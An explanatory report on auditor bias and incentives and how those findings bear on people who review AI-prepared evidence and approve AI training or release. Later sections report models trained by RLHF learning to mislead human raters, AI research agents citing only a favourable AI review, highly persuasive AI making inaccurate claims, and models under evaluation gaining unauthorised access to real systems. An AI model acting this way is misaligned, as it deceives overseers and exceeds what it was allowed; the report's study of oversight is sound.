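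Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported readings as within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. Under the new rules, the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80 percent smaller. In their introduction, Duflo and colleagues call the re-measured factories under the old rules a random sample, but they explain in a footnote that they chose these factories mainly to include auditors who worked under both systems. This choice probably matters little, because they compared each auditor's reading with a second reading from the same factory.

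Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firms reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from the new rules attracting more honest firms. The difference also suggests that firms knowingly misreported under the old rules, although different teams within a firm may have done the work under each system.

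The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It makes sense that the dirtiest factories cut the most, since the regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a factory's electricity, for factories far above the limit. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the 0.21 difference, which falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1 percent of readings.

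### What Gujarat can teach financial auditors

Every factory under the new rules got all of the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped. But the researchers introduced it for all of these auditors at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

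Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If the factory still chooses its auditor, lenient auditors will get the work even if a central fund pays them, and a reputation for leniency remains valuable even if colleges repeat the measurements. A randomly assigned auditor may still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost.

More checking alone achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the project's funder, describes a parallel experiment in which government inspectors roughly doubled their visits, from two to four a year. The inspectors cited more violations, but preliminary results showed an estimated fall in pollution of about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The extra visits may still have had some effect.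 The researchers think the effect was weak because an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty.

Duflo and colleagues present their results partly as a test of the claim that auditors find it psychologically impossible to be independent. The auditors clearly responded to better incentives, but the claim concerned auditors who are deeply involved with a client and sincerely misjudge its accounts. The auditors in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each factory, and many seem to have made up the numbers. The results are therefore better evidence about deliberate false reporting than about motivated reasoning.

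The biggest obstacle to copying the system in financial audits is that nobody can measure how much of the retailer's $30 million will go unpaid, whereas a college can return to the same chimney and measure its pollution again. A second auditor could make a new estimate, but two careful auditors may reasonably disagree, and if both start from management's 2 percent, their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right. The firm could wait a year and compare the estimate with actual defaults, although one large customer's bankruptcy could make a sound estimate look careless.

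Random assignment and central payment don't depend on a second measurement, so they would transfer more easily. They would remove the auditor's reason to please the finance director, but she would still see his figure and could anchor on it just as much as if he had hired her.

### Changing auditors regularly

Mandatory rotation, a milder reform, forces a company to change its auditor every few years, so the auditor has less to lose by annoying the client. In the earlier example, waiving a correction was worth $400,000 to a firm that might otherwise lose $2 million in future profit. If only one year and $200,000 of profit remained, waiving it would be worth $40,000. The auditor might also be more careful knowing that a successor will soon read the file. Duflo and colleagues mention that three former SEC chairmen spoke in favour of rotation when Congress was drafting the Sarbanes-Oxley Act,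 but Congress didn't adopt it.

The main objection to changing auditors is that a new auditor has to learn the business. This fits the archival finding that longer auditor-client relationships tend to go with better audits. Duflo and colleagues themselves suggest that centrally assigned financial auditors should keep a client for more than a year, because learning a client's books is expensive.

Gujarat's old rules required a form of rotation, since an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, but false reporting was still common. A factory that had to replace a lenient auditor could hire another lenient one. So rotation probably does little by itself if the client still chooses the replacement.

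### Telling readers about the conflict

Regulators often require advisers to disclose a conflict of interest and leave the audience to adjust for it. American companies, for example, must publish what they pay their auditors for non-audit services.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. In their experiment, advisers helped other people estimate an unknown value and earned more when those people guessed too high. The advisers exaggerated more when the people they advised knew about this incentive. Those people discounted the advice somewhat, but not nearly enough, perhaps partly because they anchored on it. As a result, they ended up worse off than they would have been without the disclosure.

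*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two likely reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser may exaggerate strategically because she expects her audience to discount what she says. She may also feel that she has given fair warning and is now free to look after herself, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, suspected that the result of the 2005 experiment depended on how little the audience could do about bad advice. They paired 202 students as advisers and investors. Each adviser knew that a hidden number lay between 26 and 50, so an honest estimate was 38. But advisers earned more the higher their investor guessed. Unlike the 2005 audience, investors could refuse to invest, and the adviser then lost the bonus. In some versions, investors could also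 pay 10 points to fine an adviser 25 points for bad advice.

| Averages in Church and Kuang | Adviser's distance from 38 | Investor's error | Investor's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict hidden, no fines | 20 | 22 | 93 points |
| Conflict hidden, fines possible | 20 | 23 | 102 points |
| Conflict disclosed, no fines | 15 | 22 | 112 points |
| Conflict disclosed, fines possible | 10 | 14 | 134 points |

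Disclosure alone did not increase the bias, and disclosure combined with fines halved it. But the evidence that disclosure alone is harmless is weak, because the advice varied so much that disclosure could have reduced the bias by about 15 points or increased it by about 5.

The fines worked even though advisers had little financial reason to fear them. An adviser who suggested 80 instead of 38 would gain about 17 points if the investor believed her. Only 15 percent of the investors who knew about the conflict chose to use the fine, so she would lose less than 4 points to it on average. Either the advisers overestimated the investors' anger or they disliked being punished more than they disliked losing the money.

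Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that such encouraging results apply outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This objection seems to apply to Church and Kuang's game, where an adviser who knows that the number is at most 50 and suggests 80 can hardly believe her own advice. But an auditor who has persuaded herself that 2 percent is a fair allowance doesn't think she has anything to correct, and the threat of a fine may not change that.

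In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy warn that mandatory disclosure can make biased advice worse, and may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients. They studied advisers who had a reputation to protect and told clients what jars of coins were worth. Those advisers competed for the people who relied on their advice, whereas auditors compete for the company they are judging, so competition can reward biased judgments rather than honest ones, as it did in Gujarat.

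### When doing one thing right excuses the next

Licensing could affect auditors even without a disclosed conflict. Auditors of many American public companies must judge the company's internal controls as well as its financial statements. These controls include the checks that stop staff from recording the wrong inventory value. If the controls are bad enough to let a material misstatement through, the auditor reports a "material weakness" and should then examine the accounts more carefully. Bauer and colleagues suspected that she might instead become more lenient, because she feels she has already done her duty.

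Researchers gave 89 audit seniors a case about a furniture manufacturer with $100.8 million of old inventory. The audit team thought the evidence could support a write-down of up to $75.6 million, and the finance chief wanted $39.8 million. Some seniors read that they and their team had decided to report a material weakness, and others read that they had found none. Each senior then gave the smallest write-down they would accept, and the researchers converted it into the highest inventory value that senior would allow.

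A second experiment tested 118 auditors with more experience, mostly managers. Some first listed either three reasons to maintain audit quality or three ways to maintain it.

| Highest inventory value allowed in Bauer and colleagues | No weakness reported | Weakness reported |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors | $32.0 million | $41.3 million |
| Managers, no exercise | $36.0 million | $47.8 million |
| Managers, after the exercise | $47.9 million | $36.0 million |

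Seniors who had reported a weakness allowed the client $9.3 million more, more than four times the $2 million that counted as material. The evidence is moderate, with one-tailed p-values of 0.02 for the seniors and 0.06 for the managers who skipped the exercise.

Bauer and colleagues also asked the audit seniors about their decision on the controls. Those who had reported a weakness felt more strongly that doing so showed their objectivity and warned investors, and seniors who felt this way tended to find the client's write-down more legitimate. This fits licensing, but it also fits the simpler idea that the seniors thought readers had already been warned and could protect themselves. However, the seniors were nearly as lenient when the weakness concerned derivatives, a kind of financial contract, as when it concerned inventory. Readers learn very little about inventory from a warning about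 derivatives, so this result favours licensing.

Luippold and others found evidence of the opposite in a 2015 experiment. Auditors whom management had steered toward an area with errors became more suspicious of an odd figure elsewhere. Bauer and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, suggest that the results differ because these auditors had found a problem but had not reported it to anyone outside.

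The exercise on audit quality removed the effect among managers who had reported a weakness, whether they listed reasons or methods. It seems to have made managers who had reported no weakness more lenient, by about $12 million. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and the evidence is borderline (p = 0.065). They suggest that the exercise makes people act consistently, so an auditor who has found no problem with the controls then finds none with the inventory.

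On average, the managers allowed an inventory value of $41.9 million both with and without the exercise. A firm that gave the exercise to everybody might get worse results, because material weaknesses are uncommon. These managers had encountered fewer than two on average in about eight years of work. If one client in ten had a weakness and the experiment's averages held, the exercise would raise the inventory value that auditors allow by about $9.5 million on average. Bauer and colleagues sensibly suggest giving it only to auditors who have just decided to report a weakness.

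### Which remedies have worked in real audits?

Only the Gujarat package has been tested in a randomised experiment on real audits. The evidence on rotation also comes from real audits, but those auditors weren't assigned at random, so it can't settle the argument. The evidence for forming an expectation first, changing the wording of guidance, and giving prompts comes from invented cases. The managers in Bauer and colleagues' study, for instance, spent a median of 24 minutes on theirs. The research on disclosure relies heavily on games with students, who had no professional duty to be accurate.

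The field evidence is therefore strongest for deliberate false reporting of things that someone else can remeasure, and weakest for anchoring and sincere misjudgment. An audit firm could narrow this gap fairly cheaply by randomly choosing some of its audits, having one person withhold the client's current figures until the team has recorded its expectations, and comparing how many errors these teams find with how many the other teams find.

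## How do people judge evidence that a machine has prepared?

In nearly all the audit experiments so far, a person had prepared the figure under review. But audit firms now also get evidence from AI systems. Suppose the audit firm's AI system, rather than a colleague, estimates how much of the retailer's $30 million in unpaid bills will never be collected. The auditor could trust its estimate too much or too little.

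Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. The auditor makes an error of commission if she adopts the system's wrong estimate of 2 percent, and an error of omission if she overlooks a large customer's bankruptcy because the system didn't flag it.

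Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to give advice less weight because a machine produced it. An auditor shows it if she would accept a 5 percent estimate from a colleague but doubt the same estimate, with the same support, from a computer.

### Discounting the firm's own system

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) reports algorithm aversion among auditors. The details below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*.

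The researchers gave 170 audit seniors from the four largest firms a case about a bank's allowance for bad loans. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Both had updated old property valuations to reflect rising prices, but the audit firm had used three price indices and the bank only the two that rose fastest. Some seniors read that the audit firm's in-house specialists had produced its evidence, and others read that its AI system had. The evidence was otherwise the same, and the researchers described both sources as equally reliable.

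They also varied how the bank had reached its figure. In one version, the bank applied market data to every loan in the same way, and in the other it relied more on its loan officers' judgment.

| Average correction proposed in Commerford and colleagues | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Bank used a uniform method | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Bank relied on loan officers' judgment | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

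When the bank had a uniform method, seniors who received evidence from the specialists proposed 71 percent of the full correction, and those who received it from the AI system proposed 40 percent. The uniform method deserved little extra trust, because the bank could still choose which indices went into it.

Discounting the machine helped the client here because the auditors were weighing two estimates against each other, so the less weight they gave their own firm's evidence, the more they gave the bank's figure. If the AI system had supported the bank and a human specialist had objected, the same aversion should have made the auditors stricter. Algorithm aversion can therefore make auditors more lenient or stricter, depending on which side the machine's evidence supports.

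The evidence that the bank's method matters is fragile. The researchers excluded 29 seniors who answered questions about the case incorrectly, and the difference between the two versions is not significant when those seniors are included (p = 0.16, one-tailed). The large gap in the uniform version is more convincing.

Only 4 percent of the seniors had used AI in an audit, so some of their distrust may have come from unfamiliarity. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives responded to an auditor's valuation of a patent. Executives whose companies used AI accepted an amount nearly 20 percent closer to the auditor's valuation when an AI system had produced that valuation than when a person had. The experiment did not randomly assign companies to use AI, though, and executives who like AI may be more likely to adopt it.

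### Auditors and generative AI

More recent experiments suggest that reliance depends on factors largely unrelated to whether the advice is right. In one described by Gies College of Business (2026), some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest, and then all of them worked on a case in which some of the information came mainly from an AI system. The researchers, writing for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), attribute auditors' resistance to AI partly to a threat to their professional identity. In another study, Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla found that reliance on an AI system's estimates depends on how the audit firm describes the system's ability to adapt, according to Gies College of Business (2025).

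Generative AI also differs from the system in the bank case because it can readily explain its answers. In *On humans and AI*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026) gave people AI advice on a financial reporting dilemma. Participants followed the advice when it came with an explanation, but seemed to discount it, and sometimes reacted against it, when it didn't. So it is risky to assume that auditors will distrust a chatbot as they distrusted an unexplained loan grade, especially since a chatbot can also give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

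Using AI for one task might also affect an auditor's work on the next. Holmstrom and Peters proposed two experiments to test this in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* They predict that auditors who automate work with generative AI will feel less motivated and then make worse judgments. This is plausible but so far unconfirmed.

These studies are about how much auditors rely on AI. To find out whether people catch its mistakes, researchers have to plant some, and most studies that do this are in medicine.

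### Planted errors

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 40 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The figures come from *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) and are converted here into error rates.

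| Share of ratings that were wrong in Dratsch and colleagues | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 17.7% | 54.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table overstates the harm somewhat, because correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists on the other mammograms. A group with no suggestions would show how much of the difference came from wrong suggestions and how much from correct ones.

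The radiologists may have been deferring to advice from any source, not to AI in particular. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave people medical advice written by humans but labelled some of it as an AI system's. Inaccurate advice made people's answers significantly worse whichever label it had. This looks more like the anchoring on a client's figure in Pike and colleagues' experiment than like special trust in machines.

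Having the AI system show its reasoning has had mixed results as a remedy. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, an auditor can check an explanation that points to a signed contract, but an explanation of why 3 percent growth is reasonable may just give her a reason to agree.

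Professionals doing their usual work may be less vulnerable than these experiments imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their real jobs. The few that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker bias, and all four studies that found no bias gave experts work that suited them. But the studies also differed in how hard the tasks were and how often the AI was wrong, which could explain some of the difference. In the mammogram experiment, experts did badly even on a task close to their own work.

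### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Forming an expectation first helped the audit seniors in Pike and colleagues' experiment. *Trusting the Tool* reports that a similar approach, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, reduces over-reliance on it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often medical experts changed a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. The study classified each estimate as above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, so the advice did slightly more harm than good by this measure.

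The paper describes the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. This rate is not directly comparable with the radiologists' error rates of 54.5 and 80.2 percent, which cover only cases with wrong advice. The 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong. If the expert had been right and the AI wrong in only 100 of them, the experts would have abandoned 38 percent of the correct answers they could have lost this way. The two studies also used different tasks, so the difference between their rates does not measure the benefit of judging first.

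Time pressure left the 7 percent figure about the same, but it seemed to make the experts' mistakes larger. The researchers did not test these results for significance, because too few cases remained after they filtered the data.

*AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians got the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Both groups diagnosed better than clinicians with conventional resources, but neither reliably beat the AI alone, which suggests that the clinicians sometimes overruled good advice. The trial supports the claim that AI can help in either order more strongly than the claim that the order doesn't matter when the AI is wrong. A clinician who always deferred to a generally accurate AI would score well without catching any of its errors.

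Asking reviewers whether the machine influenced them probably won't settle the question either. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about AI reviews of papers at a large AI conference, in which only 13.8 percent of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper. The low figure may be accurate, since nearly half of respondents also thought the AI had overlooked points a human would have caught. But people can be influenced without noticing, as the estate agents probably were by the listing price.

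### Reviewers who had already worked on the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had unusually well-prepared reviewers judge research done by AI. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an AI agent (a system that can run experiments and use tools by itself) six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and additional computing power. An author of the original paper then reviewed what the agent had written.

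Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, giving scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed the reviewers. But the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's inner workings, and when they failed, it concluded that no signal of the problem existed there, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

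He was in much the same position as an auditor who has formed her own expectation. He had spent months on the question, so he knew roughly what a good answer would require and noticed which experiments were missing, despite the long list of completed ones.

The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults but mixed the serious ones in with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it usually gave a "weak reject" where the human experts rejected the work outright. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, even though the other AI reviews were far less favourable. An approver who has only such a report to go on needs to know how many reviews there were and what the others concluded.

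The experiment is weak evidence about reviewers in general. It used only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They might have discounted the work for that reason, or preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They have released the reviews and other materials, except for one of the AI-written papers, which they held back because the original study wasn't yet public.

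The agents' papers were also unclear and over the page limit, so the results don't show whether experts would be persuaded by bad research that is well written. They also can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good paper, since neither paper was good. Ordinary reviewers, who may have only a few hours and no special knowledge of the question, might do worse. In another conference experiment, two committees judged the same human-written papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

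### More work than people can review

AI can produce work much faster than people can carefully review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI. Output meant pull requests, which are proposed software changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

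By the end, AI had written about 90 percent of the changes. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of software changes in He and colleagues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

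The percentages understate the increase in unreviewed changes because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes the company used to make, 11 of them without human review, it now makes about 310, 99 of them without review. Reviewers did not obviously become lazier. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

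This differs from automation bias, because a reviewer can run out of time without trusting the machine. After the goal was set, AI-written changes received about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to approval.

The thinner review hadn't visibly damaged the software. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught the errors, or much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary. But somebody has to notice a problem before undoing the change that caused it, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss many defects. They didn't plant errors, so nobody knows what share the hurried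 reviewers would have caught.

The figures also come from a single company that was keen on AI. Its developers chose when to start using the tools, and much else changed over the same two years. The figures are still good evidence that human review can shrink while approval rates hold steady, so a steady approval rate gives little assurance that people are reviewing as much as before.

### AI that argues its case

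An approver might read an AI system's finished analysis, or might question the system about it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, members of the public discussed a British policy question and rated their agreement with a position on it before and after the conversation.

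The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, they shifted opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters. After coaching that included practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

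The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages to match, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive.

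More claims are a problem if some are false and people can't recognise which. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changing people's minds.

For someone who has to approve AI-prepared evidence, the result about false claims is more worrying than the victory over the debaters. A reviewer who judges an analysis partly by how thorough it feels could think it is strong because it makes 37 claims, without checking any of them.

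Still, the experiments differ from professional review. The participants were strangers in an online study, had no files to examine and would not be held responsible for their answers. An auditor can pause the conversation, ask for a bank statement and return the next day. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the researchers measured persuasion rather than error. They also instructed the AI to persuade, which a company preparing a safety analysis might not do.

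Time might also reduce the AI's influence. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, its effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less useful for approvals than for opinions, since an approver may have signed long before she changes her mind.

### What training on human approval rewards

A common training method can make a model more persuasive even if the developer never tells it to persuade anyone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers. The developer usually trains a second model to predict those judgments, then adjusts the first so that its answers score higher. The training therefore rewards answers that people approve of, which overlap only partly with correct answers.

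A simple calculation shows where the two come apart. If *p* is the share of answers that are correct, *a* the share of correct answers that raters approve, and *b* the share of wrong answers that they approve, then:

approval rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. They approve 70 percent overall. Training could raise this to 80 percent by making 80 percent of the answers correct, or by leaving accuracy at 60 percent and making the wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 65 percent of them. Someone who saw only the ratings couldn't tell which had happened. In the second case, about a third of the approved answers would be wrong, up from less than a quarter before training.

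In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then gave people only a few minutes per answer to judge whether it was right. Training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks, even though nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs.

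The models were small by today's standards, and the time limit made the judges easier to fool. With more time, they would presumably have approved fewer wrong answers, so approval would have depended more on accuracy. But people who rate AI output also save effort where they can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

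Later research on persuasion supports this. In 2025 Hackenburg and other colleagues reported in *Science* that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive, including further training, also tended to make their claims less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so training a model on those listeners' reactions would have done little to favor accurate claims. However, accuracy varied widely between the models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A model can therefore be both persuasive and accurate if its developer rewards both.

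Developers can avoid human raters where a computer can check the answer, for example by running tests on a program. For open-ended work they could use AI reviewers, and Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable one could lead to rapid progress in training. In their study, the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, but every final paper was bad, so they couldn't tell whether it could distinguish good papers from bad or would have rejected anything. A lenient AI reviewer would have the same weakness as a hurried person, because a model trained on its approval could improve its score by producing wrong answers it tends to accept.

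## Which of these biases would affect people who approve AI training or deployment?

People who approve training runs or releases at an AI company would probably repeat auditors' mistakes only where they share the conditions that produced them. Some of those conditions clearly apply, such as reading a finished figure before anything else. Others apply only to some reviewers, such as having a client who can take its business elsewhere.

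### Who signs, and what they read

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

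Many decisions are made before a Risk Report is ready. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, thezvi writes that Anthropic held a much shorter review, mostly discussions among key people, before its staff began using an internal model called Model 2. The evidence in such early reviews comes mostly or entirely from earlier versions of the model.

OpenAI divides the work differently. In 2025, its Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a board committee. OpenAI applies the risk assessment in its 2026 governance framework to released models and, in some cases, to models that only its staff use.

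The approver often reads something like a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* breaks its argument about misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) into eight claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly.

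That argument relies heavily on work done by AI systems. As thezvi describes, Claude models monitor how staff use Claude, and researchers read about 50 of the flagged cases a week. Another Claude model reviews changes to the company's code, and a third checks whether training tasks might reward seeking power. Claude also reviewed the risk assessment, and Anthropic included that review in the report. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

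People still prepare much of the evidence. For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge whether its model could automate research, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But the share of evidence that people can check may shrink. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. Anthropic expects that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and writes in its policy that reviewers should then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

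An inference from auditors to people who approve AI training or deployment is direct if the condition that produced the effect in auditors is clearly present at sign-off. It is conditional if the presence of that condition depends on how a company arranges the review, and weak if the condition may be missing or the audit evidence is thin.

### A failure rate seen too early

People can anchor on a figure merely by seeing it before they make their own estimate. The audit seniors who anchored on a client's gross profit had seen the client's figure first, but had no reason to favour the client. An approver who reads a report's result before making their own judgement is in the same position, so the inference from auditors to approvers is direct.

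Here is an invented example. An AI system tests a new model and reports that it breaks its safety rules in 0.2 percent of trials. From the record of earlier models, the reviewer would have expected 1.0 percent. She investigates any gap of more than 0.5 percentage points, and this gap is 0.8 points, so she should investigate. But suppose she reads the report first and anchors as strongly as the audit seniors did, with an index of 0.85:

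anchored expectation = 1.0 − 0.85 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.32 percent

The gap is now 0.12 points, and she investigates nothing.

This could happen even if she were less suggestible than the seniors. The remaining gap is (1 − *k*) × 0.8, where *k* is the index, so it exceeds 0.5 only if *k* is below 0.375. Even the estate agents' rough figure of 0.49 would leave a gap of about 0.41 points, too small to trigger the investigation.

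Nobody has measured the index for people who approve AI models, and the figure of 0.85 comes from one experiment on an unfamiliar client. The index could be lower for a reviewer who has tested many similar models. The medical trials at least show that a machine's wrong suggestion can lead experts away from the right answer.

Much of sign-off also involves words instead of numbers. Anthropic might rate a risk overall as "low" or "very low", whereas the anchoring experiments mostly used quantities. The seniors' mistake did spread from their estimate to their choice of explanation, so a reassuring label could plausibly have a similar effect, but this extrapolates further from the experiments than applying findings about profit to failure rates.

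Approvers also see the conclusions of earlier reviews. Anthropic claims in its August report that experience with its earlier models makes a severe hidden problem in the new ones unlikely. That experience is evidence, just as a client's record of accurate estimates is, but it also resembles the prefilled workpapers that led auditors to miss changes in risk. The inference from auditors to AI approvers is again direct, and it matters most when the new model differs a great deal from the old ones, because the old conclusion is then least useful and the reviewer most needs to notice the change.

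### What the argument leaves out

A finished argument gives the approver a list of things to check. The auditor of the garden centres could confirm every item in the client's model and still miss the new competitor. Similarly, an approver could confirm that a safeguard works without checking whether it is switched on.

Something like this happened at Anthropic, which has filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on traffic through the platforms the company uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A test of the filters' accuracy would not have revealed the gap, because the filters were not running on those platforms.

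Anthropic also missed a faulty assumption about its tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a contractor's test environment had an internet connection it shouldn't have had. According to thezvi, models had this unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A reviewer who examined only the scores from those runs would probably not have learned about the connection.

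Neither case shows that a prepared argument misled anyone, since the people involved may never have looked, but both show that errors an item-by-item check would miss do happen. The inference from auditors is direct as far as the condition goes, although the audit evidence here comes largely from interviews and inspections of bad audits.

### A stake in the launch

Motivated reasoning requires a preferred answer and enough ambiguity to justify it. The approver's employer usually supplies the preference, so the AI system doesn't have to. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Delaying a model could now disappoint many shareholders. *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that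 Anthropic had warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

Anthropic's policy bars people with a financial interest in the company from serving as outside reviewers. The company could hardly apply the same rule to its chief executive, so the people who make the final decision can have a financial stake that would disqualify an outside reviewer, whose opinion is only advisory.

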